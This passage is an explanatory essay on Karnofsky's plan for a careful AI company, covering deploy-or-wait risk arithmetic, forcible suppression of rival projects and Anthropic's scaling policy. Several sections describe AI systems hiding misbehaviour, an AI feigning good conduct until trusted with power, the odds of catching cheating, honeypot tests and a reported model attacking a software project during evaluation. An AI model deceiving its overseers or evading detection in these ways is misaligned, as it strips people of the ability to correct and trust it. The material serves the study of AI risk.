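Any answer Magma's AI gives a customer could become a rival's training data. Selling the AI widely, as Karnofsky hopes, may therefore make Magma lose its lead sooner, while restricting access would protect fewer people. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a hospital that Magma wrongly suspected might then receive bad security advice without knowing it.

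A rival that copies a model's abilities through distillation still needs chips to run the result. McGuire says Chinese developers still rely heavily on American computing power, and that K3 has to run on advanced chips, almost all of which US firms make. A rival might therefore match Magma's best model but be able to run far fewer copies. Since Karnofsky's reply to Byrnes depends on aligned systems outnumbering the others, control of chips may matter as much as how many months ahead Magma's models are.

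### Stopping dangerous projects by force

If safe AI cannot contain dangerous AI, Karnofsky's fallback is to stop people from deploying dangerous AI. IAIA would recommend that governments suppress AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military action, or would authorise them to do so if it had the power. Governments have suppressed dangerous technologies before, such as chemical weapons and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, largely through treaties, inspections and sanctions.

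Karnofsky suggests using AI to develop surveillance and weapons, and also giving important AI chips features that let outsiders monitor their use or shut them down. He wants whoever approaches governments to already have good relationships with them, because an alarmed government might rush to deploy the most advanced AI it can. He can imagine Magma, as a last resort, deploying AI that carries a real risk of catastrophe, if rivals' AI is even more dangerous.

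This resembles what Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls a "pivotal act". He means an action, probably one that needs powerful AI, that would prevent anyone else from destroying the world with misaligned AI. His best-known example is building a system that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He uses it to show how drastic the act would have to be and does not propose doing it.

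The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to planning for such an act. A company that intends to disable everyone else's AI gives outsiders good reason to fear it. They may then speed up their own AI development, refuse to cooperate or try to stop the company first. Critch would rather have many institutions share the work of making the world safe, so that no single developer has to force the result on the others.

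Karnofsky avoids the term because he sees other ways for things to go well, and does not want it to restrict the discussion. Alignment could become cheap enough for everyone to use, or a convincing demonstration of danger could lead governments to regulate. AI could also fix security holes so well that defenders gain the advantage over attackers. In each case, many people and organisations would contribute, possibly over years.

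Karnofsky's drastic measures differ from a pivotal act mainly in who decides to use them. They ideally have the backing of governments and an international body, and they come after gentler methods have failed. The difference is smaller if one company supplies the weapons and one government uses them. Critch's objection would then apply to Karnofsky's plan too, particularly if rivals knew about the fallback in advance.

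### How rivals might react

Rival states might act against Magma before seeing how it uses its lead. Under a theory of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that sees a rival close to dominance through AI will sabotage the rival's project. The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, and escalate to bombing data centres. Because each state knows that sabotage is likely, it has a reason not to try for dominance. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

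If the theory is right, a larger lead makes Magma less safe. Rivals have the most reason to act just before Phase 2, when Magma's AI is about to become decisive but does not yet protect anything. Magma may say its aims are defensive, but an AI that finds security holes to fix could also find holes to exploit. The cryptographic flaws are an example, because other governments cannot know how the US government will use its early warning.

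Sabotage also requires a state to notice a project in time and to damage it without starting a war. It may fail if the project is secret or spread over many sites, or if the important advance is an idea that can be stored on a laptop. And it would damage careful projects as well as careless ones, which might leave a less careful developer in the lead.

### An agreement or a halt

Magma and its government could instead reach an agreement with rivals before deploying decisive AI. They could offer a share of the benefits, guarantees against attack and a say in how the AI is used, in return for inspections and limits on dangerous projects. Both sides have something to gain from a deal at that stage, because neither is sure who will win and the rivals can still cause trouble. After deployment, the weaker side would have to rely on the winner's goodwill.

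Karnofsky includes something similar, but only in Phase 3. If several powers could each hope for permanent dominance, he imagines IAIA brokering an enforceable compromise, possibly with different actors governing different parts of the world. Concern about sabotage is a reason to begin such talks in Phase 1. He also suggests that parties could give one another access to the monitoring features in their chips, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. One obstacle is that some developers see no danger. Another is time, because an agreement that takes three years to negotiate won't help a company with a six-month lead.

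A halt goes further and binds Magma too. Yudkowsky now argues for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and Clymer's plan also favours a long pause whenever developers can plausibly agree on one. The case for a halt is strongest if Byrnes is right about offence and defence, because if good AI cannot stop bad AI, building it first only makes the danger arrive sooner. A halt also does not require anyone to prove that a powerful system is aligned, and inspectors can look for large data centres without understanding the models inside them.

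But a halt would have to last until alignment was much better understood, and in the meantime cheaper training methods would make secret projects easier. It would also delay AI that could repair existing weaknesses, and it would not remove models that people had already downloaded. Enforcing it might take the same threats as Karnofsky's fallback, but governments could make them on behalf of a rule that applies to everyone. Rivals may find that easier to accept than one company's supremacy.

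### How close is the world to an IAIA?

No existing body does all of IAIA's tasks. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) come closest on the technical side, since both have experts who test powerful models, including foreign ones. But they work for two allied governments, so China has little reason to treat them as neutral, and neither can order a developer to stop. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose AI models, but only those on the European market.

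Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the two institutes tested the model's hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that these were well below those of the newest leading models. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. There was no effective IAIA, which could have pressed Moonshot to fix the safeguards or keep the weights private. Moonshot released the weights in late July, and nobody can now recall the copies.

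## Can a company judge when its AI is safe enough to deploy?

With no IAIA to rule on whether a system is safe, the company that built it must decide. Karnofsky proposes that the company deploy the system if deploying is less risky than holding back. He admits that both risks are hard to assess, and that a company can easily persuade itself that its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

### The rule in numbers

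Let *a* be the chance that the company's own AI causes a catastrophe if the company deploys it. Let *d* be the chance that someone else's AI causes one despite the company's defence, and *w* the chance that someone else's does if the company waits. The total risk from deploying is *a* + (1 − *a*)*d*, because either the company's AI causes a catastrophe, or it does not and someone else's does. Deploying helps only if

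*a* + (1 − *a*)*d* < *w*, which is the same as *a* < (*w* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *w* is 20% and the company's defence would reduce the risk from others, *d*, to 12%. Then *a* must be below about 9%. If the defence is weaker and *d* is 18%, the AI has to be safer, with *a* below about 2.4%.

| Case | *a* | *d* | Total risk if the company deploys | Total risk if it waits |
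|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company believes | 5% | 12% | 16.4% | 20% |
| Its AI is more dangerous than it believes | 12% | 12% | 22.6% | 20% |
| Its defence is weaker than it believes | 5% | 18% | 22.1% | 20% |

Either mistake is enough to make deployment harmful. Deploying could also make *d* larger than *w*, for instance if rivals distil the company's AI and catch up sooner, and in that case no level of safety would justify deployment.

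The company can also spend a few months making its AI safer before deploying it. Suppose six months of work would cut *a* from 5% to 2%, with *d* still at 12%. The risk from deploying would fall from 16.4% to about 13.8%. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of someone else causing a catastrophe during those six months is below about 3%. If rivals make progress in the meantime, *d* may rise, which would reduce the benefit of waiting.

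The more companies face this decision, the more likely it is that at least one gets it wrong. If five equally careful companies each have a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does. A company that underestimates the danger is also likely to deploy first. Karnofsky wants a high bar for knowingly deploying AI that might cause a catastrophe, because anyone in that position may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

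The risk also adds up over the rounds of Karnofsky's cycle. If each new generation of AI carries a 3% risk, five generations together carry about 14%.

### Why the company's own risk is hard to estimate

To estimate *a*, a company has to infer how its AI would behave with real power from how it behaves without that power, because it cannot count past catastrophes. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him and then turn on him.

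Training can make evidence of an AI's safety less reliable because, as Karnofsky and Cotra both warn, penalties may teach the AI to hide its misbehaviour. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing wrong at all. People would then give it more responsibility and make it more capable. Researchers who suspected its motives would have little evidence to show anyone. The AI's main difficulty would be that its developer might retrain or replace it before it gained power.

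Evidence from existing models already casts doubt on whether a company can judge this. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. The institute also reported in December 2026 that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

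Methods that work on one generation of AI may also fail on the next. A stronger system may recognise a test that fooled its predecessor, or do work that its supervisors can no longer follow. Even for AI of roughly human ability, Karnofsky finds it plausible that alignment is trivially easy and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard".

He suggests several ways Magma could learn more about whether its AI is safe. It could put the AI in a simulated world where it seems able to seize control, and see whether it tries. To make the temptation real, Magma could promise to spend $10 million on running the simulation whatever the AI does, then shut down both the AI and the simulation. An AI that wanted resources could get them immediately by seizing control, whereas if it behaved well, it would be gambling that some future AI would repay it. Magma could also look for signs of deception inside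 the model, and ask experts and forecasters with good track records to estimate the overall risk.

AI companies publish safety frameworks, but these rarely contain the estimates the rule needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reviewed five of them in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. MIRI found that the frameworks almost never address how much risk remains after every precaution, or the chance that a developer fails to foresee a dangerous capability, fails to notice that its AI has acquired one, or cannot protect against it.

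### Lifland and Siegmann's response

In 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the researcher Charlotte Siegmann wrote a detailed response to Karnofsky's nearcast, which he commented on in draft. They were less optimistic than he was about catching deception.

Karnofsky argued that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less attractive to an AI, particularly if Magma gives extra-large penalties for the kinds that are hardest to detect. Lifland and Siegmann reply that supervisors must also know how often they miss deception. Suppose an AI gains 1 point when it cheats unnoticed and loses 2 when caught. If supervisors catch half of all cheating, the AI loses half a point on average each time it cheats. If they actually catch only 5%, it gains 0.85 points on average.

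A larger penalty does not necessarily help. At a 5% detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points for cheating to lose points on average. But if the supervisors also mistook 5% of honest work for cheating, honest work would lose points on average too, and the AI might learn to do nothing useful. An AI might also not be motivated by reward in the way the scheme requires.

Lifland also put the chance that Magma would avoid a catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, and Siegmann put it at 56%. They thought that after a few months of full-time thought their estimates might end up within 10–50% and 42–78%, respectively. Lifland reached 25% by adding up the chances of four ways Magma might succeed. The most likely, at 10%, was an unforeseen theoretical insight. Siegmann combined the chance that AI is aligned by default with the chance that Magma fixes the AI if it is not.

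These estimates cover Magma's whole effort, including the danger from rivals, so they are not estimates of *a*. Still, two people who had studied the same scenario closely disagreed by 31 percentage points, and in the illustration above a difference of a few points is enough to change the decision on whether to deploy.

Lifland and Siegmann expected little from extra effort on AI risk. To judge what doubling that effort would achieve, they asked what would happen if half of the people working on it, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland thought the chance of success would shrink by about 3% of its value, from 25% to about 24.3%, though he called his figure very rough. Siegmann thought it would shrink by 0.4% of its value. Lifland reasoned that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. If he is right, a company that takes more care than its rivals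 may not have much safer AI.

### When the careful company should defer

Lifland and Siegmann think luck plays a large part in alignment, for example in which research approach a company happens to choose, so the company that works hardest on safety may not end up with the safest AI. In their example, one firm has a 10% chance of building AI so well aligned that people could safely give it control of the future, while a less careful rival has a 4% chance. They say that when the careful firm tests its system, the result will lower its estimate of its own chance below 4% more than half the time, and it should then prefer to let the rival try.

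Whether this is true depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time, for aligned and misaligned systems alike. The careful firm's system then fails 82% of the time, and a system that fails has only about a 1.2% chance of being aligned, so the firm should defer, as they argue. If the test is right 70% of the time, the system fails 66% of the time, but a system that fails still has a 4.5% chance of being aligned, so the firm should not defer. In this example, a failed test justifies deferring only if the test is right more than about 73% of the time.

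Because so few systems are aligned, a system that passes the 90% test still has an even chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems can hide their aims well enough to pass as often as aligned ones do, passing is no evidence of alignment.

The example also leaves out that the careful firm could fix its system and test it again. But it shows that being the more careful company is not enough reason to deploy. Lifland and Siegmann propose that leading developers agree to deploy whichever system is best aligned, no matter who built it. They expect companies to find it hard to give up the prestige of deploying, and suggest giving more credit to those that hold back.

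### The case against the careful racer

Karnofsky assumes that Magma is a good actor. Critics object that real companies assume the same about themselves, and that the belief gives them a reason to race.

The decision rule shows how this can happen, because the more dangerous a company thinks its rivals are, the more risk it may accept from its own AI. With *d* at 12%, a company may accept a risk of about 9% from its own AI if it puts the danger from its rivals at 20%, and about 20% if it puts that danger at 30%. Two companies that each consider the other reckless could therefore both deploy under the rule, even if each was wrong about the other.

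By racing, a careful company can also create the danger it is trying to prevent. To attract the money and talented staff it needs, it has to show that it can compete, and its products then put pressure on everyone else. One reader of a later post by Karnofsky made this argument in 2023 and guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The reader also thought that such a company would oppose any rule that seriously slowed it down.

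In a more recent critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the company would have added to the race for years to gain a few weeks of safety work.

Each round of Karnofsky's cycle is meant to give Magma more money, wider influence and stronger AI. If the cycle works, one company could end up with more power than most governments, and the public would have no vote on how that power was used. Even perfectly aligned AI would not solve this, since it would do what the company wanted. Outsiders bear the risk if the company is wrong to call itself careful, yet they cannot easily check that claim and have reason to doubt it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, guessed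 that OpenAI had partly lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky's 2023 post describes a "playbook" for reducing AI risk, a set of moves that could each help even if the others fail. One move is to build a successful but careful AI company. It could pay for safety research, develop practices that others copy, and give experience and influence to people who worry about AI. With a lead of several months, it could also have its AI do a great deal of alignment research.

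He thinks a careful company can do this without speeding up the race much, by not releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already have. He told the reader who blamed Anthropic for lost months that releasing a product earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. He had worried more about speeding up the race in mid-2022, before ChatGPT drew money and attention to the field. Afterwards, he thought one more competitor made less difference, though he remained ambivalent.

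That reply is weaker for a company that leads. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the leading OpenAI and Google models, so Anthropic was no longer just matching what others had released. It did withhold Mythos Preview from the public, the kind of restraint Karnofsky had in mind. The reply also depends on many companies already being in the race, and critics can answer that companies claiming to be careful helped bring that about.

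Karnofsky concedes to critics that helping AI companies is the trickiest move in the playbook and the one with the most potential for harm. He also concedes that outsiders can't reliably tell whether a company's leaders will behave well, because until AI is truly dangerous, those leaders can always say they must move fast now to do good later.

In the post, Karnofsky discloses his wife's role at Anthropic and her significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. He added the equity after readers complained that her job title alone was too little information, but he declined to give the amount. He says the conflict might affect his views. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he has never cared much about money but doesn't expect anyone to believe him, and he tells listeners to judge his arguments instead.

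That is reasonable advice for his general arguments, but it helps less with a decision to deploy, because much of the evidence is inside the company. Karnofsky is less enthusiastic than he once was about unusual company structures that could put safety before profit. He regards Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a growing say over who sits on the company's board, as an experiment rather than a guarantee.

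Karnofsky shares the concern about power, and told 80,000 Hours that his biggest worry about AI is that AI systems or malicious people could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He hoped to persuade Anthropic to adopt a plan to guard against people using AI to seize power. Such a plan would be more convincing if someone outside the company could enforce it.

### What if rivals do not stop?

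GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version replaced that promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

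*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's critical account of how far Anthropic broke its promises, says Karnofsky argued for the change. Karnofsky had helped develop such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic only after it made the original commitments. He told 80,000 Hours that he and METR never meant the policies as promises to stop regardless of what rivals did. METR's early guidance let a company continue if its competitors had equally capable and equally unprotected models and it was open about doing so. The policies were supposed to push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on.

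In the same interview, he said he would personally stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the company was unsure about either, he would ask what a pause would achieve. It might alarm the world into regulating AI, or rivals might dismiss it and carry on. He called this a political judgement and said he could not name a test result that would settle it.

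This is a serious gap in the rule, because a capable AI that hides its aims would leave the company unsure. The company would then have to decide by predicting how governments and competitors would react, and it may be no better at that than at judging its own AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them. These could correct some of the company's errors about its AI, though reviewers can only assess the evidence from existing tests.

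Anthropic has continued to argue that developers should slow down together. In June 2026, it called for a way to slow or pause development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). In September, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call for slower development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

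Musk and Altman's support for a slowdown is awkward for Karnofsky, who said in 2025 that he would be very surprised if Musk secretly wished to slow down. If they meant it, a deal among the leading American companies is more feasible than he thought, and the danger from rivals is a weaker excuse for going ahead. But supporting a slowdown in public commits them to little, and it was unclear what limits the companies would accept.

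Amodei's case for continuing resembles Karnofsky's. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that building AI is unlike rolling dice because the odds of disaster depend on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it matters who builds them. That is true, but it supports a company going ahead only if that company does these things well enough.

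On 6 December 2026, Amodei said the US industry should not pause unless China did too. He thought the chances of that were "very low" but that it was worth pursuing, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would also have to be verifiable. Under that condition, an American company would probably carry on even if it believed all its domestic rivals were willing to stop. Unless a government intervened, the company would hold back a dangerous system only if it recognised the danger itself.
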